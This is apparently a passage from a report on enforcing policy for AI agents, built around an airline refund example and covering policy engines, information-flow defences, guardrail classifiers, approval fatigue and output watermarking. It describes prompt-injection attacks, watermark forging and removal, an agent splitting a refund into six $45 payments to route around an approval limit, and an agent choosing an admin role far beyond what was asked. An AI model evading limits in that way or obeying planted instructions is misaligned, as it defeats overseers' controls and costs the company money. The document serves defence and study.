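The refund amount comes from the model's tool call, which is safe as long as the payment system pays exactly the amount that Rule C checked. The number of flown legs and the staff approval have to come from the airline's own systems, because an instruction planted in a booking record could lead the model to report that the passenger hadn't flown.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction between facts from a user's sign-in token, which the model can't alter, and arguments that the model writes. But one of its sample rules blocks refunds more than 90 days after an order and takes the order date from the tool call. Unless other code checks the date, a model that supplies the wrong one could refund an order past the 90-day limit.

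*PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy in τ²-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that supplied the flown-leg rule, into 43 requirements. To apply 29 of them, software needs information from the conversation or an earlier lookup as well as the tool call's arguments. An airline may therefore need to do more work to get reliable facts to the policy engine than to write the rules.

#### A gap in the refund rule

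Writing the $50 rule in code also means deciding whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole booking, which the English version left open. Under Rule C, the agent could pay the $180 as four refunds of $45 without anyone's approval. Attackers might well try this. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns one-page written policies into rules for tool calls, includes a test in which an attacker splits $30,000 into three transfers. The airline could prevent split refunds by adding earlier refunds on the same booking to the amount that Rule C checks.

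### How prose becomes rules

A company with hundreds of pages of policy will probably want a language model to write the first draft of the version software can read, although an airline with only two rules can write it by hand.

Turning a written policy into rules can produce quite different results. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a model that turned the τ²-Bench airline policy into 16 rules in a single step. The rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), researchers had an AI tool draft rules from the enforceable parts of the airline, retail and telecom policies, then corrected the drafts by hand. This produced 45 rules, two of which were stricter than the original text.

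Software can catch some bad drafts. When a model converts English into Cedar, AWS first checks that the rules refer to real tools and arguments. It then uses mathematical analysis to find rules that allow everything or can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once. But if the airline wrote $50 and the draft has $500, the draft will pass both checks, because $500 is a valid limit.

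#### How often translations are wrong

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, translated 372 English access rules into Rego. With a single prompt, the model produced correct code for 15.3% of them. A pipeline that first identified the actor, action, resource and conditions, and then tested the code, reached 50.3%. Much of the difference came from rules that the single prompt didn't translate at all. On the 77 rules that both methods attempted, the single prompt scored 74.0% and the pipeline 90.9%.

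The errors tended to make rules too broad. A rule about "the assigned nurse" could become one about any nurse. When the English policy prohibited something, the output from the single prompt often included no specific prohibition and relied on access being denied by default, which stops working if someone adds a broader permission.

Even the higher scores probably overstate accuracy, because Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted a rule as correct if it compiled and passed automated checks and tests. The pipeline derived those tests from its own interpretation of the sentence, so an error in that interpretation could produce both a wrong rule and a wrong test that the rule would pass. It also adjusted test inputs to satisfy every condition in the generated code, so the tests would miss a condition that didn't belong there.

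Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, used a fairly small open-weight model to fill in a fixed template, which ordinary code turned into rules. They then compared each rule with the meaning of its source sentence. Of 714 sentences, 95.7% produced faithful rules, including some with minor problems such as an imprecise name, and 77.0% had no problems.

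A correct translation can still be applied wrongly if the engine that applies it is too simple. The engine that Habib and colleagues used couldn't check conditions, so "students may register until registration closes" would let students register even after it closed. This made 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) too broad. They recommend leaving such permissions out of the engine and having the application check them, which is safer but means the engine no longer holds the whole policy.

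#### What human review adds

Habib and colleagues also tested a way to direct reviewers to likely mistakes. Their system translates each rule back into English and asks a model whether the original sentence supports it. A few fixed checks look for errors that this step can't detect. Together they flagged 75 of 714 sentences (10.5%), including 26 of the 31 with real errors. If reviewers corrected every error in the flagged sentences, five wrong sentences would remain. Three of those had lost a condition, which can leave a permission broader than its author intended.

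Missing rules are harder for reviewers to catch. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had models read the design documents and code of two company systems and extract the rules each system should follow. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that experts had written for the human resources system and 19.4% of those for the security operations system. Newer models would probably do better.

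Security engineers could approve a draft, reject it or request changes. They requested changes to both drafts, and the company deployed them after minimal edits. Kholkar and Ahuja don't report whether the engineers restored the rules that the models had missed. A reviewer can see a wrong rule in a draft but will notice a missing one only by going back to the source. An airline's reviewer should therefore start with the original policy and look for the rule that implements each sentence.

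Policy-as-Prompt also differs from the other methods in that it produces written instructions and examples for another model, which decides whether each input or output complies. With GPT-4o, those decisions were right 68% to 73% of the time, on 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each system. Joshi and colleagues object that using a model to decide brings back the unpredictability that a separate policy engine is supposed to remove. They are right about rules such as the refund limit, but a model can at least try to apply a ban on toxic language, which Cedar can't do.

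### Terms a program can look up

"No flown leg" is easy to translate accurately because the airline already records everything it refers to. The booking lists the legs, and the flight system records which ones the passenger took. Two honest people with access to both would almost always agree on whether the passenger had flown any of the legs.

"Do not deceive" is different, because whether a statement deceives someone depends on what the speaker knows, what the listener is likely to conclude and perhaps what the speaker intends. Suppose a passenger is entitled to $180 in cash, and the agent offers her a $200 voucher without mentioning the cash. She may have been misled even though everything the agent told her is true, and a program that compared each statement with the airline's records would find nothing wrong.

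The airline could write a narrower rule, for example that the agent may not confirm a refund until the payment system reports success. If the airline sends confirmations from a fixed template, a program can apply this rule exactly. The rule would prevent one kind of false statement, but it would not block the voucher offer.

Rules about consent and authorisation are somewhere in between, because a fact exists but the program may have no record of it.

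| Rule | What decides it | Can a program apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cancel after a flown leg | The airline's flight records | Yes |
| Get approval for refunds over $50 | The amount and a staff approval | Yes, once the airline defines how to count several payments |
| Test a network only with its owner's permission | An agreement outside the conversation | Only if someone has recorded and verified the agreement |
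| Do not write a phishing email | What the sender plans to do with it | Not reliably, because a security trainer may ask for the same text |
| Do not deceive | Knowledge, likely effect and intent | No, though it can apply narrower rules |

People can make a vague rule checkable by replacing it with a different, more precise one. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises writing "less than $10,000" instead of "reasonable". A program can apply the new rule, but a $9,000 transfer may still be unreasonable, so the policy writer has to decide whether the limit is close enough to the original meaning.

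Another option is to keep rules that require judgement and have a model apply them. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turns the τ²-Bench airline policy into 86 yes-or-no questions, which a separate model answers before any tool changes the database. This can cover terms that can't be settled by checking a record, but the model sometimes answers wrongly.

Fixed rules in code can enforce many business policies. Hong and colleagues found that such rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three agent benchmarks. The share would presumably be much lower for a general usage policy, which covers fraud, manipulation and consent more than simple facts such as whether a flight segment has been flown.

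### Whether providers should publish rules in a common format

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their usage policies in prose. There is no clear evidence that either company, or any other major provider, also publishes its policy as rules that software could apply. In 2025, Mavračić compared the usual kinds of AI documentation, including model cards, and found that none set out binding deployment rules in a form software could apply.

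A common format would help customers keep up with policy changes. With a structured version of OpenAI's November policy, the airline's software could have listed the changed rules and picked out those relevant to refunds. Cedar's analysis tools can already compare two versions of a policy and report which actions the new one permits more freely.

Writing policies in ODRL would also help companies pass rules down the supply chain. An ODRL policy can inherit every rule from a parent policy, so a cloud host could inherit the provider's rules and add its own, and the airline could then add its rules to the host's. A policy can also name its replacement, and software must then treat the old version as void and fetch the new one. That could have kept Databricks' copy of OpenAI's policy from going out of date.

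Inheritance works only if a customer can add restrictions without removing the provider's. ODRL doesn't guarantee this. If the provider's policy gives precedence to prohibitions and the airline's gives precedence to permissions, a conflict between their rules voids the combined policy. Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem how to formally extend a higher authority's rules without overriding them. The companies would also have to agree on what terms such as "high-stakes" cover, since a shared format is of little use if they interpret the terms differently.

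The main argument against a common format is that it would make vague rules look exact. In the Policy Card for the bank, the agent may make some payments by itself if the risk score is below 0.70. Software can check that threshold exactly, but the score is only as reliable as the system that produced it. A field such as `deceptive: false` would be worse, because a classifier's estimate would appear next to a fact from the flight records as if the two were equally certain.

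A file can also look compliant when the company isn't. The Policy Card validator requires every card to cite each of three frameworks at least once, including the EU's AI Act. A company could meet this requirement by adding the references without changing its agent. The format makes it easier to check for missing paperwork, but an auditor would still have to examine the agent.

There is a strong case for using a common format for rules that depend on recorded facts and for details such as a policy's version, start date and list of high-risk areas. Providers could publish those in structured form and keep everything else in prose. They should label each condition to show whether it is settled by a record, a model or a person, so that the airline knows which answers it needs to check. The prose should remain the binding version, at least until translation errors are much rarer.

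## Checking an agent's actions before they happen

The airline's Cedar rules can stop a forbidden cancellation only if the policy engine applies them to the model's request before that request reaches the booking system. The tool should run only if the engine allows the call.

Suppose the model misreads the record for booking M4T9R, which has one flown leg, and generates a cancel call. The engine denies the call under the flown-leg rule, so the booking doesn't change. The agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can explain the refusal and offer to transfer the passenger to staff.

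### What makes the check reliable

AWS advises companies to treat the model as "an untrusted actor" because the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. A rule in the prompt therefore depends on the model to enforce it, and the model is the component an attacker can most easily influence. Enforcing the rule with a separate check outside the model helps only if every call passes through the check, the agent can't alter the check, and the check gets its facts from trusted systems.

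The usual way to check every call is to put a gateway between the agent and its tools. On AWS's agent platform, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a gateway with a policy engine blocks every call that no rule permits. But it checks only the calls that go through it. If the airline's agent also had a password for the booking database, it could cancel a booking without using the gateway. The booking system should therefore accept cancellations only from the gateway.

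The rules also need to be stored where the agent can't change them, which matters most for coding agents because they regularly edit files. Failures need a safe default too. AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built, denies the action if there is any error, timeout or missing rule, so that an attacker can't get a refund approved by crashing the engine.

Getting trusted facts to the engine can be difficult on a commercial platform. According to AWS's documentation, rules in AgentCore can read little beyond the current call's inputs and details from the user's sign-in token. The earlier Cedar rule about flown legs needs a count from the flight system, so it wouldn't work there unchanged. The airline could put that check in the cancel tool itself, or run Cedar on its own servers and supply the count.

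### Kinds of check

#### Arguments and formats

A schema check rejects a call in the wrong form, such as a refund whose amount is the word "all". API validation, as Hong and colleagues use the term, also compares the call's arguments with the company's records. For example, before the cancel tool runs, code can confirm that the booking belongs to the person asking.

Even a one-line check can differ from the rule it is meant to implement. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. This mistake doesn't allow any forbidden refunds, and testing the code with a $500 refund would catch it.

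#### Least privilege

An agent that summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. But a general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and writing a new policy every time would be tedious. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from the user's request and update it as the agent learns more.

In the main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for both. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection, a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, which might lead the model to propose permission to send email. But before any update takes effect, a solver (a program that reasons about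 logical formulas) checks whether the new policy allows more than the old one. Updates that only remove permissions apply automatically, and anything broader needs approval.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they automatically approved every broader policy. Only 6% of policy updates would have needed a person's approval. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones.

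Hand-written policies did better still. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an August re-run of Progent with hand-written policies in which no attack succeeded. Under attack, the agent still completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks.

This approach bases the agent's permissions on the user's request, but at a refund desk, the user may be the one making an improper request. If a passenger asks for $5,000, a policy generated from her request might well permit it. Progent can also apply general rules that the generated policy may tighten but not relax, and the airline's $50 limit should be one of these rules.

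#### The order of calls

Some tool calls are safe only after others. An airline might block every tool until the passenger has signed in, which requires the engine to keep a record of what has already happened. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that one such system, Agent-C, followed its ordering rules perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks.

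*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language whose rules have a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger might be a refund call, the condition an amount over $50, and the response a request for confirmation. Like a Policy Card, this would let the airline state its approval rule directly. According to Bensalem and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented unsafe behaviour by coding agents in more than 90% of cases. A rule engine can still miss dangers that its rules don't describe, even if it applies every rule exactly.

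#### Where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the agent uses it. One label records whether the data is trusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Another label lists who may read the data. If an answer *z* draws on *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose the passenger and the support staff may read a booking, but only the staff may read an internal fraud note about it. A message that draws on both the booking and the note may go only to staff, so the engine blocks any such email to the passenger without having to interpret its text.

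Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this into an agent called FIDES. Once FIDES reads an untrusted email, it cannot take consequential actions that require a trusted context. To avoid triggering this restriction needlessly, it can store the email in a variable that the main model passes to other tools without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can extract specific facts from the email in a fixed format. FIDES stopped every injection attack in the AgentDojo benchmark with suitable policies. With policy enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1.

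CaMeL separates the two models more strictly. One model reads only trusted instructions and writes a short program that fixes which tools may run and in what order. The other reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. Text planted in that data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step.

That protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a small team its own CaMeL protection. One agent correctly handled planted text as data, but then included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Private data leaked as a result. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent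 had its own protection, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller for stronger models.

CaMeL and FIDES treat the user as trusted. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, but the airline can't assume that a passenger asking for money is entitled to it. Data tracking would help against instructions that an outsider planted in a booking record, but it wouldn't replace the refund limit.

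#### Human approval

A person can make judgments that the rules leave open, but the facts can change while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose staff approve a cancellation at noon, but the passenger boarded her first flight at 11:30. Just before it cancels the booking, the software should check again whether any leg has been flown. Bensalem and colleagues argue more generally that no single check can establish that an action is safe, because some of the necessary information becomes available only later. Much of their paper concerns robots, but the point also applies to refunds waiting to be processed.

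#### Neural guardrails

Some rules can't be checked against a record. The airline policy in τ²-Bench, for instance, forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the passenger explicitly asks for it. Passengers can ask in many ways, so a trained model is more likely than a list of phrases to recognise a request.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for its coding agent. Routine actions such as reading files skip it. For other actions, a classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews it again with more reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and text planted in a file never reaches the classifier.

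In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 17% of the 52 cases in which a real agent had done more than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

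### How much fixed rules can enforce

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did the most thorough study of how much fixed rules can enforce. They call these rules symbolic guardrails because code applies them using logic and gives the same answer every time.

#### Rules that nobody wrote down

They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements at all. In one benchmark, for example, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but nothing tells it that safety takes priority over the user's instructions. Another 24% gave only broad goals with key words undefined. In total, 85% had no requirements that anyone could verify from the agent's actions. The rest either had verifiable requirements or were too unclear to classify.

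An airline can therefore learn little from a high score on most of these tests about whether an agent will follow the airline's rules. The finding doesn't show that 85% of companies have no usable rules, because benchmarks aren't a sample of commercial systems.

#### Which requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues then went through the requirements for three agents: the τ²-Bench airline agent, an in-car voice assistant and a medical-records assistant. Fixed rules could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the voice assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical-records assistant. The total, 93 of 126, is the 74% mentioned earlier. Of those 93, 95% needed only simple measures, such as checking arguments against records, asking for confirmation in a fixed way or showing a standard message, and the other five needed rules about the order of calls or data tracking.

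The overall share depends heavily on the medical assistant. Hong and colleagues used language models to generate its requirements because the original benchmark had none. Without the medical assistant, the share rises to 86%. Both shares might differ for another company's policy.

The remaining requirements covered tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common-sense judgments. A company can sometimes change one of these requirements so that it can be enforced. For example, it could block compensation until a passenger types the exact word "compensation", but most passengers entitled to it would never find out that they had to type the word.

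#### What happened to task success

Finally, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with the rules in the prompt alone, and again with the enforceable rules in code as well.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, with rules in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
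| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical assistant break its rules, it broke them in 62% of runs, and in 78% with a more general set of tools.

With the rules in code, violations fell to zero in every case, as they had to, because the same checks that counted violations now blocked them. The agents still completed at least as many tasks, which is more informative. On the airline benchmark, the agent using GPT-4o completed six more tasks out of 50, a difference that could easily be chance. The other two agents' gains were statistically significant, although the medical assistant's was not when compared with the more general tools.

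Hong and colleagues think the error messages explain the gains. An agent that wrongly cancels a flight has failed the task, but if a check blocks the cancellation and explains why, the agent can try something else.

In the airline test, the code checked whether a passenger owned a booking by comparing the booking's owner with a user ID that the agent supplied. This would be risky in a real system, because a passenger who convinced the agent that she was someone else could pass the check. An airline should take the ID from the passenger's sign-in instead.

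### Six refunds of $45

An agent that learns from error messages can also learn to avoid a rule, for instance through the gap in the airline's refund rule described earlier. Suppose the agent requests a $270 refund and the engine denies it for lack of approval. The agent then requests $45, and does so five more times. The engine allows each payment:

6 × $45 = $270.

Nobody has approved anything, and every decision was correct under the rule as written. The agent may simply have found a way to finish the task, without malice or confusion.

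Cedar can't prevent this by itself because it keeps no record of earlier requests. It evaluates each request on its own facts, so it treats the sixth refund like the first.

The fix suggested earlier, a running total of refunds on the booking, gives the rule a memory. Let *T* be the amount already refunded on the booking and *a* the new amount. The agent may pay without approval only if

*T* + *a* ≤ 50.

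The first refund passes because $0 + $45 is less than $50. The next would bring the total to $90, so it goes to staff. The agent has paid $45 on its own instead of $270.

The total has to come from the airline's payment records. If the software kept it in the conversation, the passenger could reset it by opening a new chat. An agent may also send several tool calls at once, and if the engine checks all six refunds before recording any of them, each check will use a total of zero. The payment system therefore has to add each refund to the total in the same step as the check, and subtract it again if the payment fails.

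The airline also has to decide whether to total payouts by booking or by passenger. A total per booking won't stop someone who has six bookings, while a total per passenger would delay honest frequent flyers. A reasonable arrangement would use the booking total for approvals, plus a daily limit on everything the agent pays out. The daily limit would cap the loss from a trick nobody had anticipated, though it wouldn't identify the fraudster.

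### What commercial platforms offer

AWS has the most developed fixed rules of the platforms described here. AWS says security staff can change them without touching the agent's code. The gateway also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny. Since June, companies have been able to combine both kinds of guardrail. AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) that rules can use the results of checks for problems such as harmful content and exposed personal data. If one of those checks is wrong, the decision based on it can be wrong too.

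HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that a company can add its own code before or after each tool call to handle anything the rules can't express. The airline could keep its running total in that code.

OpenAI's tools for building agents put more emphasis on pausing for human approval. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer marks a `cancel_order` tool as needing approval, and the run stops before the tool executes. Another OpenAI page shows that the requirement can depend on the call's arguments, so the airline could apply it only to refunds over $50. Developers can also run a guardrail before the agent starts or at the same time. Running them together is faster, but the agent may have already begun work when the guardrail detects a problem, so an airline should finish the check before the agent does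 anything that moves money.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards replacing routine approvals with neural checks. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that the classifier would review actions by default for subscribers on several plans. In October, the company said it would extend this to most Claude apps. Users' permission rules still apply before the classifier, except for rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. This safeguard might have stopped an agent that kept looking for ways around a refund limit, but not one whose $45 refunds all went through.

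### Where the checks fall short

#### General-purpose agents

An airline can list what its support agent should do, but such a list is much harder to write for an assistant that can browse the web, edit files and run any command. Hong and colleagues found no benchmark for general-purpose agents with verifiable rules that applied across tasks. They recommend that companies use specialised agents with few tools wherever mistakes would have serious consequences.

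Data tracking partly solves this problem, because its rules concern where information goes and don't require a list of tasks. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the command line, where a short command can start several programs with effects that are hard to predict. The system runs each command in isolation, records what the command reads, and checks file changes before applying them. It also checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can recall data once it has been sent.

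Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task and completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. That seems a good trade for a company worried about leaks, though somebody still has to label the company's files and data sources correctly.

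Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, add that studies often overstate how much fixed rules reduce task completion. Earlier work found a reduction of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but it compared an agent that is not allowed to ask for help with an unprotected one that, in practice, would need a person to approve its risky actions. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, which allows a fair comparison at each level of human effort.

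#### Harmless steps that add up

The running total catches split refunds because someone anticipated them. But an agent could also give the same passenger a $50 refund, a $50 voucher, a $50 fee waiver and a $50 upgrade. If each tool has its own limit, the passenger receives $200 without anyone's approval. The airline can set one limit for all four, but only if it notices that they all give away money.

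Data can also leak through a combination of ordinary actions, such as looking up a booking and then emailing its details. Data tracking handles this better than a list of forbidden combinations, because the label recording who may read the booking details stays attached to them whatever steps come before the email.

#### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also tested whether people catch dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

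Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, and developers would probably be more careful with their own systems. Even so, the gap is large enough to support NIST's warning that people stop reading what they approve.

As well as asking less often, a company can ask about more meaningful decisions. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an agent given an email with ten tasks can ask the user once whether to trust the email, instead of asking about each task. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than earlier designs. People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This supports showing airline staff the whole case, including the fare, the reason and any earlier refunds, rather than just a request to pay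 $180.

Classifiers can take over routine reviews, but Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes. An 11% miss rate may be acceptable for commands on a developer's laptop, but the airline should also have a fixed limit for large payments.

#### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose a passenger has flown the first leg of her journey when a storm makes the airline cancel the second. The rule forbids the agent to cancel her booking because she has already flown one leg, although the airline may well owe her money. A fixed rule doesn't cover exceptions that its authors left out. Sending denied requests to staff solves this reasonably well, unless the storm strands so many passengers that staff can't review all their requests.

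The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a call can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Neural guardrails can help catch such calls. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. If an agent wrongly promises a refund in a chat message, a check on tool calls has no payment to block. The airline can use fixed templates for confirmations and a classifier for the rest of the conversation, but it may still have to honour a promise that the classifier missed.

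## Proving which system produced an output

Suppose a passenger sends the airline a screenshot in which its agent promises her $780, but the same message in the airline's log says $180. The passenger could easily have edited the screenshot, but the airline could also have edited its log, so a court has no obvious reason to believe either side. Both would be better off with a copy that neither could alter without detection.

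### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a word or a film. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't show where data came from, because a forger can also compute the hash of a forged message.

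A digital signature adds a pair of mathematically linked keys. The airline keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Signing the refund message takes three steps:

1. The airline's software puts the message, the booking number and the time into one record and computes its hash.
2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and sends this with the record.
3. Anyone who receives a copy computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

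If the passenger changes $180 to $780, the hash in the third step no longer matches, and she can't make a new signature without the private key. The checker also needs to know that the public key belongs to the airline. A certificate signed by a trusted authority confirms this.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. That person might have stolen the key. The signed text may also be false, because the software signs the record whether or not the refund amount is right. A screenshot doesn't carry a signature, so the airline would have to give passengers the signed record itself, perhaps through a download link in the chat.

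### Signed records for images, video and audio

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signing media files. The signed record is called a manifest, though the public usually knows it as a Content Credential. It contains assertions about the file, such as which program made it, when, and how it was later edited. To make the manifest, the program that creates the file computes a hash of each assertion and of the content itself, lists the hashes in a claim, and signs the claim. The hash of the content forms a "hard binding" that ties the manifest to that exact file.

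The signer is usually the company behind the camera, editing program or image generator, so the record is only as reliable as that company and its software. Viewers' software accepts signatures made with certificates from issuers on a trust list. C2PA recommends creating a manifest at significant moments, such as when someone first makes a file or exports it from an editor, and otherwise as rarely as possible. Signing takes effort, and extra manifests complicate validation.

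An airline could check for provenance credentials when passengers send photos of damaged luggage. If an image generator made the photo and attached a credential, the airline's software could detect that immediately. A camera's credential would support the passenger's claim, but it would also be valid if she had photographed a fake picture on a screen.

The record is easy to remove, and many websites and messaging apps discard it when they recompress uploaded pictures. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that C2PA makes tampering evident but doesn't prevent removal. A photo that reaches the airline without a credential might come from an honest passenger whose app dropped the credential, a fraudster who deleted it, or a camera that never made one. If the app keeps the manifest but recompresses the picture, the hard binding fails, which shows that the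 file changed but not whether the change matters.

The standard's partial remedy is a "soft binding", meaning a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint of its appearance. Software can use it to look up a stored copy of the manifest if the original is lost. This works only if someone stored a copy and the watermark or fingerprint survives whatever happened to the picture.

### Watermarks in text

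Attached records like these work poorly for chat messages because copying the text does not copy the record. A text watermark instead puts the evidence in the choice of words.

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses a secret key and the previous token to select a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", and slightly raises the chances of the tokens on it. The list changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern. Someone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens came from them, without running the model. The test is

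*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number from the green lists and *γ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose a message has 200 tokens, of which 90 are green, and each list covers a quarter of the vocabulary. Chance alone would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.12. Then

*z* = (90 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 6.5.

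Fewer than one unmarked text in a billion would score that high if each token were an independent trial. Repeated phrases break this assumption because the same pair of tokens always gives the same result, so a detector should count each pair only once.

#### Short and edited texts

The test needs a reasonably long text. A 20-token refund confirmation with the same proportion of green tokens would have nine, for a *z* of only 2.1, and about one in 25 unmarked messages of that length would have at least nine. The test also needs text that could have been worded differently. A watermark can't change booking number K7Q2M, because it has only one correct spelling.

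Editing weakens the signal further. If someone replaces half of the 200 tokens and the new ones are green only by chance, the expected green count falls to 70 and *z* to 3.3. A detector with a threshold of 4, which keeps false alarms rare, would miss the watermark. The real loss would be greater because each green list depends on the previous token, so replacing one token also disrupts the test of the next. In later experiments where people paraphrased watermarked text, Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

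#### SynthID

SynthID, which Google uses to watermark text from Gemini, chooses tokens through a knockout tournament rather than by raising the model's scores for a fixed green list. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and scores derived from a secret key determine the winners. The detector checks whether the tokens in a text have unusually high key-derived scores. In the version Google chose for Gemini, each token keeps its original probability when averaged over the random scores, so the watermark should have little effect on quality. Google tested this on nearly 20 million Gemini replies and found practically no difference in users' ratings.

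Tournament sampling doesn't solve the problems of short or predictable text. Google acknowledges that SynthID works less well on factual answers, where the model has fewer ways to vary the wording, and that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

#### Forged watermarks

An attacker can also add a watermark to text the model never wrote. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which attackers could learn enough about a green-list-style scheme, just by querying the watermarked model, to forge the mark on arbitrary text or remove it. The study didn't test a production service, but it weakens the case for treating a high score as proof in a dispute, since a passenger could, in principle, fabricate a watermarked promise.

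A low score is even weaker evidence, because the author may have used a model that doesn't watermark its output, or a short or reworded passage from one that does. A teacher or employer who treats a missing watermark as proof that a person wrote the text makes the same mistake as an airline that assumes a photo without a credential came from a camera.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the article also requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, and that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot.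 AI-generated text doesn't need the label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the Commission, the article's duties apply from August 2, 2026.

The Commission published the final code of practice on June 10. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), independent experts drew up the code, which sets out practical steps for complying. Like the EU's code for general-purpose models, it is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

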